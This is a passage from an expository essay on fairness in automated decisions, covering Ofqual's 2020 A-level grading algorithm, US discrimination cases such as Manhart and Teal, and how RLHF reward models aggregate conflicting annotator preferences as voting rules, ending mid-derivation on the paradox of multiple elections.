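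In another case, a firm interviews 20 of 100 minority candidates and 20 of 100 others, but deliberately picks weak minority candidates so that it can later cite their poor performance as a reason not to recruit from that group. Dwork and colleagues mention a milder version that apparently happens in practice, in which auditors count the interviews and the firm takes less care to invite the best minority candidates.

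The last problem concerns who is chosen within each group. An advertiser can show an advert to equal shares of two groups, but choose people in one group who are likely to want the product and people in the other who are very unlikely to. Most of those who click then belong to the first group, and members of the second who would have wanted the product don't see it.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

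On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled A levels, the exams that most English university applicants take at 18, because of COVID-19. It wanted the distribution of grades to follow a similar pattern to other years. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used statistics to fix how many pupils at most schools would receive each grade, and used teachers' rankings to decide which pupils would receive it.

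For every subject, teachers submitted the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and a ranking of their pupils. According to Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020), the teachers' grades alone would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how pupils would perform on a good day. A teacher could defend each of those grades to the pupil, but every year some pupils have a bad day, so the grades were implausibly high overall. Schools also differed in how optimistic they were, so without some adjustment, pupils with strict teachers would have lost out to equally able pupils with generous ones.

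Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the adjustment, which worked as follows for each school and subject:

1. Take the grades that the school's pupils achieved in the subject over the previous three years.
2. From national data on how A-level grades relate to GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16, calculate the grades to expect of those past pupils and of this year's pupils.
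3. Shift the school's past distribution by the difference.
4. Give out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
5. Turn each pupil's position into a mark, and set national grade boundaries on those marks to achieve an appropriate standard overall.

The third step uses the formula

$$P_k=c_k+r\,(q_k-p_k)$$

where $P_k$ is the predicted share of pupils with grade $k$ or better and $c_k$ is the school's past share. The expected shares are $q_k$ for this year's pupils and $p_k$ for past ones. The factor $r$ is the proportion of pupils with usable GCSE records, this year or in the past, whichever is lower.

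A pupil's own GCSE results therefore counted only towards the distribution for the whole class. In larger classes, the teacher's grade for the pupil did not count at all.

### An invented class of twenty

Suppose 60 pupils took a subject at one school over the past three years and three of them failed with a grade of U. This year's class has 20 pupils and slightly better GCSE results. Sixteen of them have usable records, so $r=0.8$, which is a lower proportion than in the past.

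| Grade | Past share with this grade or better | Adjustment (points) | Predicted share | Pupils with this grade or better | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 5% | +0.8 | 5.8% | 1 | 1 |
| A | 20% | +2.4 | 22.4% | 4 | 2–4 |
| B | 50% | +4.0 | 54.0% | 11 | 5–11 |
| C | 80% | +4.0 | 84.0% | 17 | 12–17 |
| D | 90% | +2.4 | 92.4% | 18 | 18 |
| E | 95% | +0.8 | 95.8% | 19 | 19 |
| U | 100% | 0 | 100% | 20 | 20 |

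The prediction gives 4.2% of the class a U. In a class of 20, that is 0.84 of a pupil, which rounds to one, so the lowest-ranked pupil fails, even if her teacher predicted a D and all her work was good enough to pass. In Ofqual's worked example, a class of 35, the lowest-ranked pupil also gets a U at this stage. A class of $n$ pupils gets at least one U when the predicted share of Us is above $1/(2n)$, which is 2.5% for 20 pupils.

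The national boundaries could still rescue her. Each grade covers 100 marks, and the boundary for an E starts at 100. Her place in the ranking is at 97.5% of the class, which gives her a mark of

$$100\times\frac{100-97.5}{100-95.8}\approx 60$$

so she passes only if the national boundary comes down by about 40 marks.

If each of the 20 pupils independently had a 4.2% chance of failing the exam, there was a 42% chance that none would have failed. (The chance is smaller if most of the risk lies with the pupil in last place.) The method still gives one of them a U. Across thousands of classes, surplus Us in some can offset missing Us in others, so the national total can be right even though this pupil's grade is unjustified. The method is also individually unfair if we count pupils as similar when their work is of the same standard. A pupil whose work was no better, and who was also last in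 her class, would have passed at a school where nobody had failed in recent years and this year's pupils had similar GCSE results.

Critics raised this objection before the results came out. In an email in Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a collection of correspondence about the grading, one critic warns that the method would judge pupils on their schools' past results instead of individual merit, and that it would count against improving schools.

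Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades where a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, counting current and past entries together. It considered that no statistical model could reliably predict grades for particularly small groups. But teachers' grades tended to be optimistic, so results rose sharply in some subjects with many small classes. Two pupils with equally good work and equally optimistic teachers could get different grades because one had fewer classmates.

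### Accuracy and the reversal

National results were much like those of earlier years. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 2.4 percentage points from 2019, after falling by about one point the year before. Ofqual lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades and raised about 2%. It emphasised that 96.4% of final grades were the same as the teacher's grade or within one grade of it.

Ofqual had tested the method on 2019, for which it knew the real results. At schools with at least ten entrants, more than 90% of pupils got a predicted grade within one grade of their real one in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. By this measure, a U for a pupil who would have earned an E counts as accurate. The test also assumed that schools had ranked their pupils correctly.

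Ofqual's best defence is that exams are unreliable too. It found that the method predicted the exact grade about as often as ordinary marking produces the grade a senior examiner would give. But an examiner's mistake concerns the pupil's own answers, which someone can mark again, and the pupil in last place had no exam script. Ofqual offered autumn exams to pupils who wanted better grades, and wrote that "we will never know" whether they would have done better in the summer.

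Ofqual also checked for bias against groups. It compared schools with different proportions of girls, ethnic minorities, poor pupils and pupils with special needs, and found that these differences had little effect on the accuracy of its predictions. A separate analysis of the 2020 grades found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. These findings are about averages, so they could all be correct even if the last pupil in the invented class should have passed.

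Pupils received their A-level grades on 13 August, and many protested. The decision to award the teachers' grades instead came on 17 August (*Awarding qualifications in summer 2020*, 2020). Each pupil finally received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one (*Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). No pupil did worse than under either method alone, but the share of A* grades was at least the 13.9% that Ofqual had considered implausible. The grades were therefore no longer comparable with those of earlier years, which the method was meant to ensure.

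### True averages and individual women

American employment law had dealt with a similar conflict decades earlier. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978), a US Supreme Court case, concerned a pension fund that required women to contribute 14.84% more than comparable men. The higher contribution was statistically sound, because women live longer on average and so draw their pensions for longer.

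But many of the women would die sooner than the average man. They would take home less pay throughout their careers and get nothing in return. The US Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful, because even a true generalisation about a class does not justify disadvantaging an individual it does not fit. For example, if a job requires height, an employer cannot reject a woman who is tall enough just because women are shorter on average.

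Chief Justice Burger dissented on this point. He accepted that an employer cannot bar women from heavy labour because women are weaker on average, since an individual woman can disprove the generalisation. But he argued that she cannot disprove a prediction about her lifespan until long after the pension fund has had to plan for it. Burger saw nothing wrong with applying reliable statistics where a scheme cannot be tailored to the individual. The majority replied that insurance always makes better risks pay for poorer ones, as when healthy employees subsidise the medical costs of sick ones. It added that Congress had ruled out classifying employees by sex, and that life expectancy depends on many factors, of which the employer had considered only sex.

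The *Manhart* ruling protects individuals only from generalisations about certain groups. A pension fund that used records of past illness to set contributions would also overcharge some people who went on to die early, and the ruling would not help them unless the fund's rule discriminated on one of the grounds in the law.

### A favourable total as a defence

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court rejected a defence based on the final promotion totals. Connecticut required candidates for permanent supervisor posts to pass a written exam before it would consider them further. Of 48 black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%). The black pass rate was about 68% of the white one, below the 80% that federal guidelines used as a rough threshold for adverse impact. Connecticut then chose among those who had passed, using what the appeal court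 described as an affirmative-action programme. It promoted 11 of the 48 black candidates (22.9%) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (13.5%).

Four black employees who had failed the exam sued. At the US Supreme Court hearing, the state's lawyer argued that the selection process as a whole had not harmed their group, although one part of it had. Justice Brennan, writing for a five-justice majority, answered that the law primarily protects the individual employee. An employer cannot justify discrimination against some members of a group by treating other members well. Connecticut could still win by showing that the exam measured skills relevant to the job.

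Justice Powell, writing for the four dissenters, thought this reasoning inconsistent. The employees had no direct proof that anyone meant to discriminate against them, so they relied on disparate impact, a legal theory that infers discrimination from a practice's effect on a group. Powell argued that they could not use group figures for the exam and then reject group figures for the whole process. He predicted that employers would drop tests, pay for expensive ones or hire by quota.

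Powell had a point about the legal theory. Fifty-three white candidates also failed the exam. If it measured nothing relevant, their exclusion was just as groundless, but the ruling gave them no claim because their group had done well. The favourable total still does not answer the four employees' objection, because the promotion of eleven other people did not show that the exam had measured the employees' ability to supervise.

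The Supreme Court has not overruled *Manhart* or *Teal*. It relied on *Manhart* in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), when it held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination even if the employer treats men and women alike as groups. Congress strengthened the basis of *Teal* in 1991 by writing disparate impact into Title VII. But *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about promotion exams in New Haven, limited how employers can respond to a disparate result. According to the law firm Ogletree, the Court held that fear of a lawsuit alone does not justify a race-based decision at the expense of people who had passed. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but it did not change the statute, so employees can still bring such claims themselves.

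### When both kinds of fairness are possible

Whether a rule can satisfy both statistical parity and individual fairness depends on how much the groups differ. Dwork and colleagues measure this difference with the earthmover distance, the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for the group to match the other. If no two people are more than 1 apart, this distance equals the largest gap in decision rates that an individually fair rule can produce. The gap can therefore be at most 5 percentage points for groups 0.05 apart, but up to 40 points for groups 0.4 apart.

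Enforcing parity between very different groups can make a decision independent of the trait it was meant to be based on. Suppose a lender offers better terms to people with good credit, and almost everyone in a minority has poor credit. Parity requires the lender to show the better offer to the minority as often as to the majority. Individual fairness then requires the lender to treat people in the majority with poor credit the same way. The lender ends up giving everyone the same chance of the better offer, whatever their credit.

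Dwork and colleagues propose keeping parity between groups and similar treatment of similar people within each group, while relaxing that second requirement across groups. Their method matches each minority member to the most similar majority members, as closely as an even matching of the two groups allows, and gives that person the average of the treatment those majority members receive. This makes it harder for a firm to pick weak minority candidates on purpose, but it also means that some similar people in different groups are treated differently.

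Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, asked when the most accurate predictions that satisfy parity are also individually fair. They excluded constant predictions and lotteries, which meet both standards but are useless. The strict version of individual fairness requires identical outcomes for people with identical qualifications. Under mild assumptions, it conflicts with parity unless the original predictions already satisfied parity, because correcting a gap between groups means adjusting the predictions differently for each group.

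A looser version requires only that people whose qualifications differ by less than $\epsilon$ get outcomes that differ by less than $\delta$. Both standards can then hold if the correction needed between groups is small enough. Xu and Strohmer prove that when full parity would need too large a correction, partial parity is still possible without any loss of individual fairness, provided $\epsilon<\delta$.

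Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that measures of individual and group fairness can conflict but the principles behind them do not. In one example, an employer adjusts a hiring model to help women, and a rejected man points to women with similar qualifications who got interviews. Whether his complaint is fair depends on whether unequal opportunities hid some of the women's ability. If so, the women he points to were stronger than their applications suggested, and a better measure of similarity would reflect that. If not, the employer needs another reason for the adjustment. Binns concludes that once the decision-maker has stated such assumptions, the two measures seldom both apply and still conflict.

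This argument clarifies the dispute but doesn't settle who is right about the women's applications, and it offers little to the pupil in last place. Binns points out that even an individually fair model treats everyone with the same recorded features alike, so individual fairness is a special case of group fairness. Someone who wants a judgment on their own case can object to both kinds of fairness.

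### The right to be an exception

In 2022, Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan proposed a right to be an exception to a data-driven rule, which addresses this objection. They reject the presumption that a rule suits a particular person because it is accurate on average. The duty of care they propose grows with the possible harm, so choosing an advert for someone may need only a moment's thought, while denying bail needs much more. The right does not guarantee a favourable or even a correct decision.

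The pupil in last place would have a strong claim. Her rank was the only judgment of her own work that affected her grade, the prediction was uncertain for a class of 20, and she could lose a university place if she failed. Ofqual could have respected her right by requiring someone to look at a pupil's work before lowering the teacher's grade.

Such a check would have been expensive because it would have applied to 39.1% of A-level grades. Checking only grades that differed from the teacher's by two or more would have reduced the share to 3.6%, but would have missed a pupil who received a U after their teacher predicted an E. Judging people more individually also requires more information about each person, which reduces their privacy, and leaves fewer comparable cases on which to base a prediction.

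Reviews can also introduce mistakes. Suppose a rule gets 9,500 of 10,000 decisions right, and reviewers spend 15 minutes on each decision. If they correct all 500 errors but wrongly overturn 5% of the correct decisions, they add 475 new errors. The reviews take 2,500 hours and reduce the total number of errors by 25. The reviewers would do far more good if they could first identify the decisions that are likely to be wrong.

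## Averaging the preferences of annotators

A reward model gives each response one score, even if the annotators who compared the responses wanted different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes mistakes and the identity of the annotator, since developers usually pool annotators' choices anonymously. It also includes the annotator's goal. For example, a developer may ask some annotators to pick the more helpful response and others to pick the less harmful one, and then mix their answers.

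Let $u(a,z)$ be the value of response $a$ in hidden context $z$, for example to annotator $z$. If annotators always choose the response they value more, pooled comparisons of $a$ and $b$ show only how often $a$ wins:

$$p(a,b)=P_z\big(u(a,z)>u(b,z)\big)$$

An annotator who values two options equally counts as half a win for each. Fitting a reward model turns the resulting win rates into a single ranking, so it works as a voting rule.

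### Reward models and the Borda count

The Borda count of a response is its average win rate against all $m$ responses, with a comparison against itself counted as half a win:

$$BC(a)=\frac1m\sum_b p(a,b)$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks responses by their Borda counts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response whose reward is higher by $t$ wins with probability $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$.

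1. Fitting chooses the scores $r$ that make the recorded comparisons most probable. If the scores implied fewer wins for a response than annotators gave it, a higher score for that response would fit better. If they implied too many, a lower score would. At the best fit, the implied and recorded win rates therefore agree for every response, so $BC(a)=\frac1m\sum_b\sigma(r_a-r_b)$.
2. Let $f(t)=\frac1m\sum_b\sigma(t-r_b)$ be the average win rate of a response with score $t$. This function is the same for every response, and it rises with $t$.
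3. Since $BC(a)=f(r_a)$, one response scores higher than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the first step to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Zermelo and several later authors assumed that all the comparisons reflected one set of strengths. The theorem describes what the same calculation does when people disagree.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, evenly chosen pairs and a score that can take any value for each response. Dai and Fleisig point out that real annotators differ from voters. A voter typically ranks every candidate, whereas an annotator sees only a few responses, and the reward model must also score responses nobody has compared. Training therefore only approximates the Borda count. In a small test with artificial data, though, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned scores agreed closely with Borda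 counts and differed from average values.

An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training applies this rule even when developers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences. The rule is not neutral, because it ignores how strongly people prefer one response to another. For each person, it scores a response by the share of the others that the person ranks below it, then averages these scores across people. A response that someone ranks above 90% of the others scores 0.9 for them, whether getting it over the others makes a trivial difference to them or determines if they can go to college.

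### Pell Grants and the strength of preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This makes the chatbot slightly better for most users and much worse for students who need to know about the grant to see how they could afford college.

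Suppose 80% of users gain 1 point each when the chatbot replaces the grant information with other content, and 20% lose 20 points each. The replacement changes average benefit by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.2 points. But it wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher by $\ln 4\approx1.4$. The table adds two variations.

| Low-income users | Loss to each of them | Average effect of leaving out the grant | Share of comparisons it wins | Choice by reward | Choice by average benefit |
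|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | −3.2 | 80% | Leave it out | Include it |
| 20% | 2 | +0.4 | 80% | Leave it out | Leave it out |
| 4% | 20 | +0.16 | 96% | Leave it out | Leave it out |

As in the earlier example of 100 chatbot users, comparisons do not record how much anyone loses. The first two populations therefore produce identical data, and any method that ranks responses from such data alone gets average benefit wrong for one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that even with unlimited comparisons, no fixed method can always recover the ranking by average benefit. The reward model's ranking can be wrong even if, in every pair, a majority chooses the response with the higher average benefit. It is right under a restrictive condition, roughly that people's deviations from the average value are independent and follow the same distribution for every response.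 The grant information violates this condition because it matters enormously to a few people.

In the first row, the developer has optimised the wrong aggregate, and maximising average benefit would protect the low-income students. In the last row, it would not protect them, because each still loses 20 points but there are too few of them for their losses to outweigh everyone else's gain of 1. This happens when their share falls below 1/21, or about 4.8%. A low-income student in the last row has the same objection as one in the first, but it is now an objection to maximising the average.

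Giving strong preferences their full weight can also be risky. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Averaging reported values would also let users gain influence by exaggerating. Some researchers nevertheless want richer feedback than a choice between two responses. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on variation in human labels, argues that such choices obscure differences between people even when the data identify each annotator, and that ratings of single responses preserve more of them.

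### Five people choose a colour

The Borda count can also overrule a majority. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, imagine asking five people for their favourite colour:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Red | Green | Blue |
| Three people | Blue | Red | Green |

Three of five people rank the colours blue, red, green, and the other two rank them red, green, blue. If a colour gets one point each time a person ranks it above another colour, red gets 7 points, blue gets 6 and green gets 2. A reward model would therefore favour red, although most of the people put blue first. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this counterintuitive and argue that a language model should give the answer that most people rank first.

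There is a good case for red, however, because two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last. Suppose everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at $s$ and their last at 0. The average value is $(2+3s)/5$ for red and $3/5$ for blue, so red is better on average whenever $s$ is above one third. Red also does better in a person-by-person comparison. If the answer is red, the three people who wanted blue each lose $1-s$, and if it is blue, the two who wanted red each lose 1. Blue is therefore the rejectable output whenever $s$ is above zero, even though a majority chose it.

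Halpern and colleagues describe this as a general tendency of the Borda count, which rewards broad acceptability more than strong support from a narrow majority. They also report the classic criticism that the method favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

A more serious weakness is that the choice between red and blue depends on green, which nobody ranked first. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. Adding near-copies can also change the result, even if no one's opinion of red or blue changes. If the candidates included four almost identical "blue" answers, and people were indifferent between them, each would have an average win rate of 54% against the other five candidates, and red would have 52%. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, so the learned scores can depend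 on how many versions are in the training data.

The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If two of the three people who prefer blue falsely ranked red last, red would fall to 5 points and blue would win with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence a reward model.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the colour example on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, with 2,048 simulated comparisons per experiment. After RLHF, the model almost always answered red when there were three colours and blue when there were only red and blue. A lead of 7 to 6 was enough to make red nearly certain, because the final step of RLHF moves probability towards the highest-scoring response unless the penalty for drifting from the starting model prevents it.

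### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback avoids giving each response a single score. Developers first train a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the probability that a person would prefer one to the other. They then look for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest rival:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a random person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Since both players have the same options, neither can have an advantage, so the resulting policy wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any rival policy.

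Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that this procedure applies a voting rule called maximal lotteries. If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, the rule always picks it, so the answer to the colour question is blue whether or not green is an option. Sometimes there is no such response. Suppose one person ranks red above blue above green, a second ranks green above red above blue, and a third ranks blue above green above red. Then a majority prefers red to blue, blue to green, and green to red, and the rule picks each colour a third of the time. In the experiments, a model trained to approximate maximal lotteries matched the rule in all these cases, while RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour in the last.

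*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that, in a test on text summaries, people's predicted preferences favoured a model trained with Nash learning over one trained with RLHF 59.8% of the time. The main drawback it lists for Nash learning is that finding an equilibrium is harder than maximising a reward.

Nash learning does not protect minorities, because a response preferred by a 51% majority can be chosen as consistently as one preferred by 99%. In the first Pell Grant example, leaving out the information wins 80% of comparisons, so a policy trained this way would always leave it out, as would one trained with RLHF. In the colour example, the two people who rank blue last would get blue every time.

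### How much average benefit can be lost

Comparisons of how well different methods serve a whole population often use a measure called distortion. (It has nothing to do with the distortion of restored images.) Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define it as

$$\text{distortion}=\max_{\text{populations}}\ \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility that the method delivers}}$$

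A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 3 means that in the worst case users' average benefit is a third of what it could have been. Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a user prefers response $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(\beta(u(x)-u(y))\big)$. Here $\beta$ measures how reliably users choose what is better for them. If a user choosing between the best and worst possible responses picks the worst 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6.

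Randomness in annotators' choices can help a developer, because people with weak preferences choose less consistently. Suppose we rescale the first Pell Grant example so that the loss of 20 becomes 1 and the gain of 1 becomes 0.05. With $\beta=4.6$, low-income users choose the grant information 99% of the time, but richer users choose the other content only about 56% of the time. The grant information then wins 55% of all comparisons, so RLHF would rank it first. If the richer users chose consistently despite their weak preference, the other content would win again.

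A little evidence suggests that stronger preferences are steadier. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of chatbot responses three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. But ten people are too few to show that the Bradley–Terry formula describes this pattern accurately.

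Gölz and colleagues proved the following limits. They assume that developers have unlimited comparisons and, in the first column, that the trained policy can differ from the starting model by any amount.

| Method | Distortion without a limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about $\beta$, at most about $\beta^2/4$ | At least exponential in $\beta$, with no upper limit for some ways of choosing pairs |
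| Nash learning | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |

These are approximations for large $\beta$. The exact limit for Nash learning is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

At $\beta=4.6$, the distortion bound for Nash learning is about 2.34, so Nash learning achieves at least 43% of the best achievable average. Without a limit on drift, the bound for RLHF is the square of this number, about 5.5, which guarantees at least 18% of the best average. Both percentages describe the worst population that satisfies the assumptions, so they don't predict ordinary performance.

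No method that gets a single comparison from each user can guarantee less distortion than Nash learning. To see why, suppose that 18.7% of users get a value of 1 from one special response and nothing from any other. The remaining users get nothing from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. With $\beta=4.6$, the minority's strong preferences balance the majority's weak ones, so every pair of responses splits 50–50. The special response is worth 0.187 on average, 2.3 times as much as each of the others, which are worth about 0.081. But the comparisons don't reveal which response is special, so if there are many responses, any method will probably fail to choose it.

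The much worse result for RLHF with limited drift comes from comparisons with responses that the model will rarely produce. Suppose nearly all comparisons of responses A and B are against a third response, C, which most users like best. These users also like A a little and get nothing from B, so both lose to C almost every time. A tiny minority values only B. Because of their votes, B can beat C more often than A does, so the reward model scores B above A. This error would not matter if the policy could switch to C. But if the starting model almost never produces C, the limit on drift forces a choice between A and B, and RLHF picks B, which is nearly worthless on average. Gölz and colleagues do not know whether RLHF can fail this badly when developers choose pairs from the starting model's own outputs.

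Nash learning avoids this error because it compares a policy directly with every other policy within the limit, including the one with the highest average utility. The proof needs only that the Nash policy does not lose to that policy on average. A near-tie in comparisons then limits how far its utility can fall below that policy's.

None of these results guarantees anything to an individual. In the last row of the Pell Grant table, leaving out the information gives the highest average benefit (0.048 on the rescaled values, compared with 0.04 for including it), so a method that leaves it out achieves a perfect ratio of 1. The 4% who need the grant get nothing, although including the information would have given them the maximum. Similarly, a distortion of 2.34 doesn't mean that every user gets 43% of their own best outcome. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not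 sufficient" for serving a varied population. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee for Nash learning does not extend even to subgroups.

### How often annotators disagree

Before fitting a reward model, many developers remove disagreement by replacing the annotators' choices on each pair of responses with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues show that this leads to another voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. It would choose blue in the colour example. For the Pell Grant question, replacing the choices this way would record a unanimous preference for other content, so nobody who used the data later could tell that a fifth of users had disagreed.

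Annotators often disagree. In *TaP* (2025), which tested ways of producing preference data, people agreed on which of two responses was better nearly 80% of the time, above the usual 60–75%. Language models doing the same task agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, so developers who replace human annotators with models may get more consistent data without any greater agreement among users. The choice of responses to compare also matters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that standard ways of collecting comparisons cannot capture some preferences, and introduces a data set meant to do better.

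Research on abusive language comes closest to showing how often a majority label overrides the judgment of the people a text is about. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech data sets, counted 48 that settle disagreements by simple majority and nine that discard disputed items. But more than half of the data sets it covers do not report who the annotators were, so nobody can check whether the outvoted annotators belonged to the group under attack.

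*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 6,822 posts about eight groups, such as Muslims, women and Black people. Three members of the relevant group and three outsiders judged whether each post would be toxic to that group, and the two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. If outsiders made up nearly all the annotators instead of half, as could easily happen when the group is a small minority, the majority label would contradict the group's members about that often. The posts were machine-written, so the rate could be different on a real platform.

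When outsiders and group members disagreed about whether a post was toxic, outsiders were more often the ones who called it toxic, especially for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. A majority label could therefore lead a moderation system to remove posts that the group finds harmless. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that group members saw.

Suvarna and colleagues also trained a language model on different sets of labels and tested it against the judgments of group members. Its accuracy was 72.3% with outsiders' labels, 74.9% with a majority vote of both sides and 75.2% with group members' labels. The last two results differ by only about two of the 669 test posts. In this experiment, including enough members of the affected group in the vote improved accuracy more than going further and using their labels alone. Suvarna and colleagues acknowledge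 that a group's combined label still hides differences between its members.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines disputed posts in HateXplain, a data set of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three annotators as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. Some of this could be carelessness, but annotators also marked the words behind their decisions. In 73.1% of the pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, the two annotators had marked substantially overlapping words. This suggests that many noticed the same words but judged their severity differently.

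A model trained on majority labels had an overall accuracy of 69%, but it matched the majority on about 80% of the unanimous posts and only 58% of the disputed ones. When it was wrong about the boundary, it gave its wrong answer an average probability of 0.71. Training on the proportions of annotators' votes did not significantly change accuracy. Modelling each annotator separately and averaging the predictions reduced confidence in wrong answers to 0.50, but it also lowered accuracy on disputed posts to 54.5%.

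Accuracy is a doubtful measure here, because it counts agreement with the outvoted annotator as a mistake. The experiment shows that a standard model is overconfident on disputed cases, but not that the minority was right. HateXplain also has no demographic information about its annotators, so it cannot show how often the outvoted person belonged to the group a post was about. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recording degrees of harm, sending disputed cases to human reviewers and recruiting annotators from the affected communities. They add that labelling exposes these annotators to abuse aimed at their own group, so the work should be voluntary and come with fair pay and mental-health support.

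### Predicting the spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, makes a reward model predict a range of scores for each response. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The predicted probability that response $a$ beats $b$ is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

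where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below $t$. Training chooses the means and spreads that make the recorded comparisons most probable. A wide spread suggests that something missing from the data, such as who the annotators were, strongly affects how people judge the response. It does not simply reflect a shortage of data, since it can remain even with unlimited comparisons.

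Developers can use the spread to avoid responses that divide people, by maximising a low percentile of the curve instead of the mean. The 1st percentile, for example, is about $\mu-2.33s$. A response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 then scores −2.65. One with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores −0.16, so it ranks higher despite its lower mean.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a data set in which some annotators had been told to choose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The data given to a reward model does not include which instruction applied to each comparison. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for about a quarter of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The more successful version of the new method roughly halved that rate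 when it scored each response by the low end of its predicted range, and it was only slightly less accurate in judging helpfulness. Predicting a range without penalising wide ones brought no such improvement.

The method worked well there because a wide spread often meant that a helpful answer was also harmful. In the Pell Grant example, however, the response that divides users is the one low-income students need. Most users would rather not see it and a few value it highly, so a penalty for disagreement could make the chatbot even less likely to mention the grant. Developers also can't tell from the spread how much anyone would lose, because the model still learns only from comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues encourage developers to examine the disputed responses themselves, which here would mean finding out who wanted the grant information and why.

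## Collective outputs that no member of the group chose

In the examples of the previous section, the favoured response was at least some people's first choice. Combining people's views can also produce an unendorsed output, one that nobody in the group would have chosen. Suppose three people vote on three proposals:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
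| Voter 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Voter 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If three people vote on three proposals and each person opposes a different one, every proposal passes by two votes to one, but nobody voted for all three. This can't happen when an odd number of people vote on only two proposals, because any two majorities share at least one voter, who therefore voted for both outcomes.

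### The paradox of multiple elections

In *The paradox of multiple elections*, Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) use the title phrase for votes in which the winning combination receives the fewest votes of any possible combination, or ties for the fewest. This definition is slightly broader than that of an unendorsed output, because the winning combination may have a few supporters.

A working paper by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker derives the condition under which a combination wins. Write YYN for a ballot with two yeses and a no, and count each kind of ballot minus its opposite:

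- $n_0$ is the number of YYY ballots minus the number of NNN ballots.
- $n_1$ is YYN minus NNY, $n_2$ is YNY minus NYN, and $n_3$ is NYY minus YNN.

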